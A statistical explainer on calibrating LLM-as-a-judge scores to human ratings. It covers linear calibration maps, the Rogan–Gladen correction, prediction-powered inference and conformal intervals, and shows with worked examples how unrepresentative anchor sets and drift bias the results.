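# Representative anchors and stationarity: the assumptions behind calibrating automated graders to human raters, and what happens when they fail

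## How a judge is calibrated to human raters, and what the method assumes

Large language models now grade much of the text that other language models produce. The grading model, or judge, receives an answer and a rubric, which is a written scoring standard, and returns a number from 1 to 5 or a verdict of pass or fail. A judge call costs cents and takes seconds, so a team can score thousands of answers before each release. The team wants to know how people would have rated those answers, but human rating is slow and expensive. To calibrate the judge, the team has people rate a small set of answers, fits a statistical rule linking the judge's scores to theirs, and uses that rule to correct the judge's scores on all other answers.

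Suppose a company has an automated judge score its customer-service chatbot's answers from 1 to 5, and people rate 100 of those answers on the same scale. On these 100 answers, called the anchors, the judge averages 3.0 and the people average 3.7. The judge then scores another 10,000 answers, called the deployment items, and again averages 3.0. Reporting 3.0 would understate the chatbot's quality, so the obvious correction is to add 0.7. This is reasonable as long as the 100 answers resemble the 10,000 and neither the judge nor the people have changed in the meantime.

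### Why raw scores are off

Judges err in repeatable ways. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists leniency, strictness, squeezing the middle of the scale and inflating scores for long but shallow answers, and reports that judge and human scores often differ by half a point or more on a 1–5 scale. When a chatbot's average score falls, its team therefore cannot tell whether the chatbot got worse or the judge got harsher. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, had four models rate recorded conversations from 0 to 10 and found that they used the scale differently, so the same score can mean different things depending on the judge.

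When a judge gives pass/fail verdicts, the direction of the error in its raw pass rate depends on what share of the answers are good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 (it passes 90% of the truly good answers) and a specificity of 0.7 (it fails 70% of the truly bad ones). Its raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are good and too low when more are. If two chatbots give good answers 40% and 90% of the time, this judge would pass 54% and 84% of their answers, so a true difference of 50 points shrinks to 30.

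A calibration map is the fitted rule that turns a judge score into an estimate of the human rating. It can bring scores much closer to the human scale, but it does almost nothing to change their order, so it won't fix a judge that ranks the wrong answers highest. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tried 17 calibration methods on five datasets of 1–5 ratings, and 14 of them beat the raw judge by a statistically significant margin. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

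### Four methods

The simplest calibration map is a straight line:

y = a + b·j

The calibration line is y = a + b·j, where j is the judge's score and y is the estimated human rating. Least squares sets the slope b to the covariance of the two scores on the anchors divided by the variance of the judge's scores, and chooses the offset a so that the line passes through both averages. The line then gives a corrected score for each item. Morandi's fit on 100 anchors was roughly y = 1.10 + 0.86·j, which turns a judge's 3 into 3.68. It also turns a 5 into 5.40, so a user has to cap the result at the top of the scale. The fit reduced an average error of 0.71 points to 0.035, but Morandi used GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones and simulated the judge with a formula, so the result demonstrates the arithmetic more than it tests the method on real raters. Züfle and colleagues instead recommend choosing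 a and b so that the judge's mean and spread match the human mean and spread, while Subasic and colleagues match percentiles rather than fitting a line.

For pass/fail judges the standard tool is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

share of truly good items = (p + specificity − 1) / J

In this formula, p is the judge's raw pass rate and J is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The anchors supply the sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in two lines. The judge passes some good items correctly and some bad items by mistake, so p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ), where θ is the share of good items. Solving for θ gives the formula, which produces a single corrected pass rate for the whole set. For the chatbot with the 54% pass rate above, (0.54 + 0.7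 − 1) / 0.6 recovers the true 40%. If the judge passes good and bad items at almost the same rate, J is near zero and the formula divides by a very small number.

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average on any scale. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for machine-learning predictions in general, from protein structures to satellite images, and for a judge it reads:

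mean human rating = judge's mean on all deployment items + mean of (y − j) on the anchors

In this line y is the rating that people actually gave. The output is one average with an interval around it. For the customer-service chatbot the estimate is 3.0 + 0.7 = 3.7, exactly the obvious repair, so the interval is where the method earns its keep. With n anchors and N deployment items, the 95% interval is

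± 1.96 × √(variance of (y − j) / n + variance of j / N)

Suppose the judge's scores and the human ratings each have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.5. The interval is then about ±0.10, half the ±0.20 that the 100 human ratings alone would give. It is narrower because the gap varies less from item to item than the human ratings do. A judge whose gap varied as much as the ratings would not narrow the interval.

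Split conformal prediction puts an interval around each item's score:

ŷ ± q, where q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest absolute residual on n anchors

The estimate ŷ comes from the calibration map, a residual is the human rating minus that estimate, and α is the miss rate the user will accept, 0.05 for a 95% interval. The output is a range for each item that should contain its human rating at least 95% of the time. The residuals have to come from anchors that were not used to fit the map, so a company with 100 anchors might use 50 to fit the map and 50 to compute residuals. With 50 residuals, q is the 49th smallest, so the second-largest error sets the width of every interval. With fewer than 19, no finite 95% interval exists. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran nine conformal methods on judge ratings. When GPT-4o mini rated the coherence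 of news summaries, one method's intervals contained the human rating 93% of the time but were close to useless, because they averaged 2.87 points wide on a scale that spans only four points.

### The two assumptions

Without further assumptions, nothing learned on the anchors has to apply to any other item. Morandi states two assumptions under which it does. The representative-anchor assumption, which Morandi calls the "pairing assumption", is that the anchors come from the same joint distribution of judge score and human rating as the deployment items. If one deployment item in five would get a 3 from the judge and a 4 from people, then about one anchor in five should show that pair. Matching the distribution of the judge's scores alone is not enough. A random draw from the deployment items satisfies the assumption, but a set of customer complaints or of the items the judge scored highest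 does not. Morandi warns that over-sampling one tail of the scores biases the slope of the line.

Morandi's recipe does not quite fit the assumption. It specifies a stratified anchor set, meaning one with quotas for different groups of items, but not how to weight the groups. Equal numbers from every score band would not be a draw from the deployment distribution. The experiments avoid this problem by sampling at random.

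The stationarity assumption is that neither the judge nor the population of human raters drifts between anchor collection and use of the calibration map. The two kinds of drift have different causes.

The judge changes when its provider updates the model or somebody edits the prompt. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* that judges behind commercial interfaces may change without users being told, and they publish the dates of their calls for that reason. As long as the human ratings still hold, the company can simply run the new judge over the old anchors and refit the calibration, which is what Züfle and colleagues recommend for every new judge.

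The raters change when the company hires a different rating firm or rewrites its guidelines, or when the same people grow stricter as they get used to better answers. The ratings on the old anchors are then out of date, so refitting on them does not help and the company has to pay for new ratings.

A change in the judge or the rater pool also changes the joint distribution, so the stationarity assumption overlaps with the representative-anchor assumption. Naming stationarity separately is still useful because even a randomly sampled anchor set becomes outdated after such a change.

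Morandi calls drift "the primary production failure mode" but does not measure it, and the experiments could not have done so because the anchors and test items came from a single random draw. Morandi suggests monitoring the slope b and investigating when it collapses. This would catch a judge whose scores had stopped following human quality, but not one that had started scoring every item half a point lower, because that change would affect a and not b.

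### Two meanings of "coverage"

Interval coverage, one of two things that papers on calibration call "coverage", is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) took the labels of a stronger model, GPT-5, as the truth. Ordinary 95% intervals built from uncalibrated judge scores contained the true value in 0 of 50 runs, because thousands of scores produce a very narrow interval around the wrong number. Intervals that included the calibration correction and its uncertainty contained the true value about 95% of the time.

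Support coverage is whether the anchors include any items of the kinds and scores that turn up in deployment. Landesberg and Narayan use "coverage" in a closely related sense in the same paper, when evaluating a new system from answers logged by an older one. For new systems that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19 to 49% of the logged answers fell within the region that holds 90% of the new system's answers. A calibration map has a similar problem when the judge gave none of the anchors a 1 or a 2. The line still returns an estimate for those scores, but no human has rated any items that received them. Morandi writes that skewed anchors break the "coverage" of a more flexible, non-linear map, probably meaning support coverage.

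Good support coverage does not secure interval coverage. The anchors may contain every kind of item in the wrong proportions.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians sort the ways in which a new population can differ from the old one by what stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the mix of items changes, but the distribution of human ratings for any given item stays the same. For example, a help desk might get mostly refund questions in June and mostly late-parcel questions in December, while customers would rate any given answer the same way in either month.

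Under label shift, the proportion of good to bad items changes, but the judge's behaviour on each kind stays the same. For example, more of the people who take a flu test in winter are ill, but the test still detects the same fraction of the ill and clears the same fraction of the healthy.

Under conditional shift, the expected human rating for a given judge score changes. In the same way, a 4.5-star restaurant rating no longer indicates the same quality of meal once restaurants start asking their happiest customers for reviews.

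These categories overlap in practice. Landesberg and Narayan describe how a change of chatbot can alter the relation between judge score and human rating, because different systems write in different styles and a judge may over-score some of them, such as long answers. A deployment set with more long answers is a covariate shift, since people's opinions of any particular answer haven't changed. But more of the answers that the judge scores 4 are now padded, so people's average rating at that score falls, which is a conditional shift. Label shift has a similar side effect, because when good answers become rarer, a larger share of the judge's passes are mistakes.

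The methods differ in what must stay the same between the anchors and the deployment items. The linear map requires the average human rating at each judge score to stay the same. Basic prediction-powered inference assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, though estimating an average only requires the mean gap between human and judge ratings to be the same in both. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and Lee and colleagues favour it because label shift changes neither. Conformal intervals require exchangeability, which means that shuffling anchors and deployment items together would not change their joint distribution. Sheng and colleagues assume exchangeability, following earlier work.

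### How many anchors

Morandi suggests 50 to 100 anchors for each combination of judge and rubric, which fairly describes common practice for a linear map. More anchors add little because a linear map has only two coefficients to learn. In Morandi's simulation, its average error per item was 0.356 points with 100 anchors and 0.359 with 1,500. A flexible non-linear map kept improving over the same range, and Morandi reserves it for rubrics with about 1,000 anchors or more.

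Other recommendations vary with the goal. Züfle and colleagues chose 32 anchors after comparing 8, 32 and 128. With 8 randomly chosen anchors, the map that did best at the larger sizes was no better than leaving the scores alone. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping at a fixed 100 or 200 labelled examples worked better than five rules for detecting convergence automatically. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 and a raw pass rate of 30% needs about 200 anchors, half good and half bad, to get an interval for the true pass rate shorter than 0.1. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a general framework for calculating the number of human labels from the precision a user wants, which is a better starting point than a round number.

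Mukherjee and colleagues tested calibration with small numbers of anchors, using two fine-tuned judges on a health-advice benchmark in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They fitted a separate linear map for each of four rubrics and measured how well the rescaled scores correlated with human ratings on the remaining items. With fewer than about 40 anchors, the 95% interval for that correlation included zero. At 40 anchors, the average correlations were 0.112 and 0.109, lower than the same judges' 0.136 and 0.154 without rescaling. Rescaling all the scores with a single line of positive slope cannot change the correlation, but fitting a separate line for each rubric and then pooling the scores can, particularly if noise makes one of the slopes negative.

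But these judges were very weak, so the threshold of 40 anchors should not be applied to strong ones. When judge and human ratings correlate at 0.14, the standard error of a slope fitted on 40 anchors is larger than the slope itself, so even its sign is uncertain. At a correlation of 0.9, close to that of Morandi's simulated judge, the standard error is about 8% of the slope.

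## Theory: the bias from anchors that do not represent deployment

Teams usually skew their anchors without meaning to. For example, they send human raters the answers that the judge scored lowest because those look most worth checking, reuse a file of customer complaints, or pick examples so clear-cut that all the raters will agree. The harm depends on what guided the choice. Choosing anchors by the judge's score can leave a linear calibration map intact, whereas choosing them by the human rating almost always distorts it. The reverse is true of the Rogan–Gladen correction for a pass/fail judge.

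### Choosing by the judge's score

Morandi's warning that over-sampling one tail of the judge's scores biases the slope holds only if the relation between those scores and the human ratings is curved.

Suppose the team has people rate only answers that the judge scored 4 or higher. At each score the anchors include, the raters still see a fair sample of answers, so the average human rating at that score is the same as in deployment. A calibration map estimates these averages. If they lie on a straight line, least squares recovers that line, on average, even when the anchors cover only part of the score range.

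The team does lose precision:

standard error of the slope = residual spread / (√n × spread of the judge's scores on the anchors)

If the judge's scores follow a normal distribution and the team keeps only the upper half, the variance of the scores falls to 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of its original value. The slope's standard error grows by two thirds, and the team needs 2.75 times as many anchors to compensate. If the relation is linear, over-sampling both tails gives a more precise estimate of the slope than a random draw would.

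If the averages lie on a curve, no straight line fits them everywhere, and least squares fits best where the anchors are most concentrated. Morandi's analysis shows that as the number of anchors grows, the fitted line converges to the best straight-line approximation of the curve, and the remaining error comes entirely from the curvature. But which line is best depends on where the anchors are, and Morandi's derivation assumes they are drawn from the deployment distribution.

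Morandi's simulated judge happens to be curved, so it can serve as an example. Without its random noise and its bonus for verbose answers, the formula is

j = −0.5 + 0.85·y + 0.4·tanh(0.9·(y − 3))

The tanh function is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so the judge's score rises by 1.21 points per point of true rating at y = 3 but by only 0.89 at y = 5. The calibration map converts j back to y, so its slope should be 1/1.21 = 0.83 in the middle of the scale and 1/0.89 = 1.13 at the top.

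Now fit the line only to anchors very close to y = 5, where the judge gives 4.13. An answer that deserves a 2 gets a judge score of 0.91, slightly off the bottom of the scale, and the line turns this into

5 + 1.13 × (0.91 − 4.13) ≈ 1.4

which is about 0.6 points too low. An answer that deserves a 4 comes out only 0.06 too low, so the team would see nothing wrong if it checked the map on good answers. Anchors that reach further down do less harm. A line through the points for true ratings of 4 and 5 has a slope of 1.06 and puts the same weak answer 0.4 too low. For a line fitted across the whole scale, Morandi puts the leftover error at no more than about 0.18.

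Noise can reverse this result near the top of the scale. Without noise, this judge never gives a score above 4.13, so any higher score in the full simulation includes positive noise. Since no rating can exceed 5, the average rating has little room to rise as the judge's score increases from 4.13 to 5. A line fitted to those anchors alone would be too shallow and would overestimate the ratings of weak answers. Over-sampling the top tail can therefore bias the slope in either direction, depending on where the tail starts and how noisy the judge is.

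Morandi's experiment, which uses GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones, tests none of this. It takes 1,700 random answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers, sets aside 200 for testing and draws the anchors at random from the rest. The linear fit is repeated with 50 random seeds. With 100 anchors, the error in the estimated mean averages 0.010 points, with a standard deviation of 0.043 across the seeds. These figures describe the error from randomly drawn anchors, not skewed ones. The warning about the slope is one sentence among the paper's assumptions, with no derivation. Sorting the 1,500 training answers by judge score and fitting the line to the top 100 would have tested the warning.

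A more flexible map can fit the curve, so it stays accurate over the range of scores that the anchors cover, even if they cover it unevenly, but no anchors constrain it outside that range.

### Choosing by the human rating

User feedback is not a random sample. Morandi treats this as a separate problem, which arises before calibration and belongs to a companion paper. But a team that takes its anchors from user feedback has both this problem and unrepresentative anchors. Unhappy customers are more likely to write in, so the anchors over-represent low ratings.

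Taking anchors from a complaints file does more damage than choosing them by the judge's score. Among answers that the judge scored 4, the file holds only those that customers disliked, so the average rating at that score is far too low. Most answers that the judge scored 1 were bad anyway, so the file is nearly representative at that score. The fitted line is therefore too flat, even if the true relation is straight.

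For scores that are jointly normal, the size of the effect has a simple formula. Let r be the correlation between judge and human scores in deployment, and let k be the variance of the human ratings on the anchors as a fraction of their variance in deployment. Measure both scores in standard deviations, so that the correct slope is r. Then:

1. At any given human rating, choosing by rating leaves the judge's behaviour alone. The judge's score is still r·y plus noise with variance 1 − r².
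2. On the anchors, the covariance of the two scores is therefore r·k.
3. The variance of the judge's scores on the anchors is r²·k + 1 − r², which equals 1 − r²(1 − k).
4. The fitted slope is the covariance divided by that variance, so the correct slope gets multiplied by

k / (1 − r²(1 − k))

If the anchors include only the lower half of the ratings, k is again 1 − 2/π, or 0.36. The slope falls to 0.53 of its correct value when r = 0.7, and to 0.75 for a better judge with r = 0.9. If the judge agreed perfectly with people, the slope would stay correct.

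The level of the line is also wrong. Suppose judge and human scores have the same mean in deployment and a standard deviation of one point each. If r = 0.7 and the anchors come only from the lower half of the human ratings, the line's estimate is 0.59 points too low for an answer with an average judge score and 1.25 points too low for one the judge scored two points above average. Prediction-powered inference, which only adds the average gap between human and judge scores on the anchors to the average judge score, underestimates the overall mean by 0.24 points. The plain average of the anchors' human ratings underestimates it by 0.80 points.

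Economists have studied this problem for decades because surveys often leave out people above or below some income. Greene's textbook chapter *Limited Dependent Variables* reports that least-squares slopes from such samples are usually too close to zero. We cannot tell how serious the bias is, the chapter adds, without knowing something about the distribution of the explanatory variable, here the judge's score. *On the Asymptotic Bias of the Ordinary Least Squares Estimator* (Greene, 1981) gives a precise expression for the bias and a way to correct it in certain cases, and finds that these results are fairly robust approximations in others. Real judge scores on a 1–5 scale are not normally distributed, so the factor of 0.53 gives a sense of the size of the bias but is not suitable for correcting it.

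Teams that pick clear-cut examples make the opposite error. An anchor set full of excellent and terrible answers has more variance than deployment, so k is above one. With k = 2 and r = 0.7, the slope is 1.34 times too steep. The judge also looks better than it is, because its correlation with human ratings on these anchors is 0.81 instead of 0.70. Medical researchers do something similar when they recruit ill and healthy people separately to evaluate a test. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text from the University of California, San Francisco, notes that such studies tend to include people whose condition is more obvious than in ordinary practice.

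Choosing anchors by their human rating doesn't change how the judge scores items at each rating, so a team can instead fit the judge's score as a function of the human rating and then invert the line. In the example with the lower half of the ratings, this recovers the correct overall mean. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the same principle for pass/fail verdicts. Lee and colleagues extend it to scales with several grades by estimating how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade.

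Correcting a judge's counts with anchors adds noise. In one simulation, a judge graded 1,000 conference papers on a six-grade scale and gave too many middling grades. It put about 312 papers in the "Weak Accept" category, where 250 belonged. With 200 anchors, the correction lowered the count to about 265, but the corrected count's standard error was five times as large as the raw count's.

### Choosing by topic, length or another feature

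A team may also pick anchors without looking at either score. It might use last month's refund questions because they are available, or choose short answers because people can rate more of them in an hour. Choosing short answers does not bias the calibration if, at any given judge score, people would give short and long answers the same average rating, but it can if the judge makes different errors on the two.

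Suppose that among answers with a judge score of 4, people would give the short ones an average of 4.0 and the long ones an average of 3.0. If 20% of the anchors at that score are long, the map learns 3.8. If 60% of the deployment items at that score are long, the right answer is 3.4, and the map is 0.4 too high. In general, the error at a given judge score is

(difference in the share of long answers) × (difference in average rating between long and short)

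which here is 0.4 × 1.0. The error disappears if either factor is zero. A team therefore does not need anchors that match deployment in every respect, only in the features that affect the judge's errors.

It is hard to know which features those are. Comparing the judge's scores on the anchors with its scores in deployment may not reveal the problem, because the two distributions can be identical even when the mix of long and short answers differs. Lee and colleagues name length, style and type of prompt as likely candidates. The chatbot that wrote the answer is another, so reusing one calibration for different chatbots is risky.

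### Pass/fail judges

For a pass/fail judge, we can work through the same choices by counting. Suppose the judge from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, grades 1,000 deployment items, half of which are truly good. It passes 450 of the 500 good items and 150 of the 500 bad ones, so its raw pass rate is 0.60.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* uses the standard set-up, in which anchors are chosen at random, independently of both the judge's verdict and the human label. With such anchors, every correction gives 0.50, apart from sampling error. The table below adds two skewed anchor sets. In one, the team chose anchors by human label, and 75% of them are good. In the other, it chose them by the judge's verdict, and 80% are items that the judge failed. The second column is based on Lee and colleagues' table of each estimator's assumptions.

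| Estimator | What must be the same on the anchors and in deployment | Random anchors | 75% truly good | 80% failed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | Nothing, but the judge's pass rate must equal the true one | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Human pass rate on the anchors | Share of good items | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Average gap between human label and verdict | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
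| Calibration within each verdict | Share of good items among passes and among fails | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Calibration within each verdict is the pass/fail version of a calibration map. It computes the share of good items separately for the anchors the judge passed and those it failed, then averages the two shares, weighted by how often the judge passes and fails deployment items.

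When 75% of the anchors are good, the judge still passes 90% of the good ones and fails 70% of the bad ones, so Rogan–Gladen gets the inputs it needs. Prediction-powered inference does not. The judge passes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of these anchors, exactly the share that are good. The average gap is zero, and the method leaves the raw 0.60 uncorrected. The general formula for its bias is

(1 − J) × (share of good anchors − share of good deployment items)

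With a Youden's J of 0.6, that is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. A better judge has a higher J and suffers less.

Choosing anchors so that 80% are items the judge failed distorts the estimates of its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that in deployment 75% of the passes and 12.5% of the fails are good. Then 1,000 anchors would contain 150 good passes, 50 bad passes, 100 good fails and 700 bad fails. The judge appears to pass only 150 of 250 good items, a sensitivity of 0.60, and its apparent specificity is 700/750, or 0.93. The deployment pass rate is also 0.60. A judge that passes 60% of good items and about 7% of bad ones could pass 60% of all items only if they were all good, so the correction returns 1.00. Calibration within each verdict is unaffected, because over-sampling the fails doesn't change what share of them are good.

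Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because they expect the share of good items to change often. Teams collect anchors in advance, often to study the judge's mistakes, and keep them for a long time, while deployment items arrive in batches of varying quality.

They support this with a simulation that uses the judge from the table. They keep 1,000 deployment items at 50% good, vary the share of good items among 200 anchors from 25% to 75%, and repeat each setting 10,000 times. Only Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased across that range. By the arithmetic above, the expected estimate of the true 0.50 ranges from 0.40 to 0.60 for prediction-powered inference and from 0.32 to 0.66 for calibration within each verdict.

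The simulation holds the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed, so it cannot test whether they stay fixed in practice. It also includes no anchors chosen by the judge's verdict. Calibration within each verdict can give the right answer even when the share of good items changes. It does so in the table's last column, where 25% of the anchors are good, against 50% of items in deployment. Lee and colleagues write that the middle three estimators in the table all require this share to stay the same, which is correct for the shift they study but not in general.

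They also make deliberate use of the fact that Rogan–Gladen tolerates choosing by human label. To get the shortest interval from a fixed number of anchors, they recommend starting with a small pilot set, for instance ten good and ten bad items, and then choosing

bad anchors / good anchors ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(miss rate on bad items / miss rate on good items)

where p is the judge's raw pass rate. For this judge and a raw pass rate of 30%, the rule would divide 200 anchors into about 160 bad and 40 good. But the team has to find 160 bad answers before anyone has rated them. The quickest way is to look among the answers that the judge failed, and that selects by verdict, which is the one thing the correction cannot tolerate. To do it properly, the team has to draw items at random and keep having people rate them until both quotas are full.

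The Rogan–Gladen correction can also fail when anchors and deployment items differ in a feature such as length. Suppose the judge has a specificity of 0.8 on short answers and 0.5 on long ones. If 20% of the bad anchors are long, the specificity estimated from the anchors is 0.74. If 60% of the bad deployment items are long, the specificity in deployment is 0.62. With half the deployment items good, the correction returns 0.59 instead of 0.50. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long answers, correcting each group, and combining the results, but they leave testing this to future work.

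### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers have long made a mistake similar to drawing anchors only from outputs the judge failed, except that their samples usually contain too many positive results instead of too many negative ones. Doctors send patients with a suspicious screening result for a biopsy and send most of the others home. If researchers then evaluate the screening test on the patients who had a biopsy, they have selected their anchors using the result of the test they are evaluating. The medical literature calls the resulting error verification bias.

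*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them. Of those, 75 have a biopsy, and the biopsies find cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and the biopsies find cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%.

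The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983, scales each group up to its full size. Three quarters of the abnormal scans led to a biopsy, so the 50 cancers found among them represent 67. Only a tenth of the normal scans did, so the 5 cancers found among them represent 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. Before the correction, the scan looked good at finding cancer and mediocre at clearing healthy people, but the reverse was true.

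The scan is abnormal in 20% of patients. With the uncorrected sensitivity of 0.91 and specificity of 0.58, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a cancer prevalence of minus 44%. With the corrected figures, it gives 23%. A negative prevalence is obviously wrong, but a positive estimate that is too high or too low looks like a real result.

The correction is valid only if the test result alone decides who has a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the test's predictive values, meaning the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, are then unbiased without any correction. Calibration within each verdict uses these same quantities. If doctors also consider other information about the patient when choosing whom to biopsy, the predictive values are biased too. The same problem would arise with a language-model judge if an engineer skimmed the failed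 answers and sent the ones that looked interesting to human raters.

Verification bias often went unnoticed in medical research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. Another review it cites found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. These figures don't measure how common the mistake is among people who calibrate judges, but they show that trained researchers can make it routinely.

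### Weighting the anchors

A team may have good reasons to over-sample the answers that the judge failed. It can correct for this by recording each item's chance of becoming an anchor and weighting the anchor by one divided by that chance. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and the Begg–Greenes correction is an example of it.

Suppose the judge from the table passes 6,000 of 10,000 deployment items and fails 4,000, and the team draws 20 anchors at random from the passes and 80 from the fails. Each failed item had an 80/4,000 chance of being drawn, so each failed anchor gets a weight of 4,000/80 = 50. Each passed anchor gets a weight of 6,000/20 = 300. On average, 15 of the passed anchors will be good and 5 bad, and 10 of the failed anchors will be good and 70 bad. After weighting, these counts become 4,500, 1,500, 500 and 3,500. The sensitivity is then 4,500/5,000 = 0.9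 and the specificity is 3,500/5,000 = 0.7, which returns the Rogan–Gladen estimate to 0.50.

The same weights also correct prediction-powered inference. When anchors are drawn in equal numbers from every score band, this means weighting each band by its share of the deployment items. If the relation is curved, a weighted linear fit gives the best line for deployment, but it does not capture the curve.

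Unequal weights reduce precision. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of equally weighted anchors as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 50 for the 100 anchors in this example. That loss may be acceptable if the over-sampled items are the ones where the judge's errors vary most, but it is hard to justify if the team over-sampled them only out of curiosity.

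Corrected estimates quickly become less precise when some items have a very small chance of selection. In Cronin and Vickers's example, if only 2 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% rather than 57%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients in which 10% had a biopsy, with chances ranging from 0.6% for the lowest tenth of test results to 34% for the highest. They measured accuracy by the probability that a patient with the disease has a higher test result than a patient without it, and set the true value at 0.75. The corrected estimates averaged 0.758, so they had little bias, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. They estimated that the 5,000 patients provided about as much information as 100 patients who all had a biopsy.

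Weighting also requires knowing each item's chance of selection. The team can calculate this chance if selection depended on the judge's score, the topic or the length, because it has these for every item. It usually can't if selection depended on the human rating. For example, nobody knows how much more likely a customer is to complain about a terrible answer than about a mediocre one, and the ratings of customers who didn't complain are missing.

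Weighting cannot correct for a hard cut-off. If the team never has people rate an answer with a judge score above 3, those answers have zero chance of selection, and there are no anchors among them to weight. The team can only assume a shape for the part of the data it didn't sample. Greene gives an example where such an assumption works well, using a newspaper report that "upper affluent" American households, those with incomes over $100,000, earned $142,000 on average and made up 2% of all households. By assuming that incomes follow a lognormal distribution, Greene estimates an average of $25,554 for all households, very close to the official figure of about $25,000. But the lognormal is a well-established description of incomes, and Greene could check the estimate against the official figure. A team that extends a straight line from judge scores of 1 to 3 up to 5 has neither a well-established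 shape to assume nor human ratings above 3 to check the result against.

A single anchor beyond the cut-off does not help much. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed a prostate cancer study that gave 403 men three screening tests and advised a biopsy if any test was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because a computer system had spotted a lesion on his scan. The Begg–Greenes method has to treat this man as representative of the other 220. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative. For an automated judge, that means having people grade a random sample of the answers it scored well.

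### Calibrating within groups

Weighting requires the team to know how it chose the anchors. Alternatively, the team can fit a separate calibration map for each group of items, such as long and short answers, so that the mix of groups among the anchors no longer matters. In the example where long answers with a judge score of 4 deserve a 3.0 and short ones a 4.0, the two maps would give those values. If 60% of the deployment items at that score are long, the average is 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 3.4, which is correct even though only 20% of the anchors were long.

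*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) develops this idea for judges that compare two answers and output a confidence that a person would prefer the first. It defines the judge's bias for a group as the largest average gap between confidence and human choices in any band of confidence, and it uses multicalibration to adjust the judge so that this gap is small for many overlapping groups at once. Measuring the gap within each band matters because a judge can be overconfident in high bands and underconfident in low ones, and these errors would cancel in the group's average.

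The groups can be ones that the user names, for example all comparisons in which the first answer is longer. The method can also look for unnamed groups in a numerical summary of the text. For a named group, the paper proves that

bias ≤ (tolerance × noise scale of the group) / (share of items that are in the group and the band)

The bound has additional terms for an unnamed group. These terms are small if the summary captures either the pattern of the judge's errors or the features that define the group. If it captures neither, a judge can pass every check the method can make and still be biased for that group.

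In tests on five datasets of human preferences, the method corrected an open-weight judge model's confidence without group labels. It reduced the calibration error linked to the order of the answers by a median of 64%, the error linked to length by 60%, and the error linked to answers from the judge's own model family by 46%. Adding group labels reduced the length-related error by about another third on average. The judge's accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. These results come from five-fold cross-validation, which fits the method on four fifths of a dataset and tests it on the remaining fifth, so the calibration and test items had the same mix.

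The average error on any new set of items is a weighted average of the errors in each combination of group and score band. If the error within each combination stays the same, a change in the mix of items changes only the weights, so the average error cannot exceed the worst error in any combination.

That proviso fails if the mix changes along a feature that the groups don't capture. If a judge is calibrated separately for long and short answers and the topic shifts from refunds to late parcels, the estimate can still be biased unless the judge's errors are the same for both topics. The proviso also fails if good answers become more common within a group. Calibration within each verdict is a simple case of calibrating within score bands, and in the table above it gave 0.66 instead of 0.50 when the anchors had too many good items. The method also can't calibrate a group that has no anchors,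 and *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* notes that such groups may go unprotected.

Rare groups are also a problem, because a shift may make them common. Other things being equal, the bound for a group that is a tenth as common is about three times as loose. The amount of data matters too. With unnamed groups, the error linked to answer order was 2.8% on a dataset of 73,900 comparisons and 13.4% on one of 709. A team with 100 anchors, five score bands, two lengths and four topics would have an average of 2.5 anchors for each combination. It can therefore name perhaps one feature, and should choose one it has reason to think the judge handles badly.

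## Theory: what unrepresentative anchors do to interval coverage

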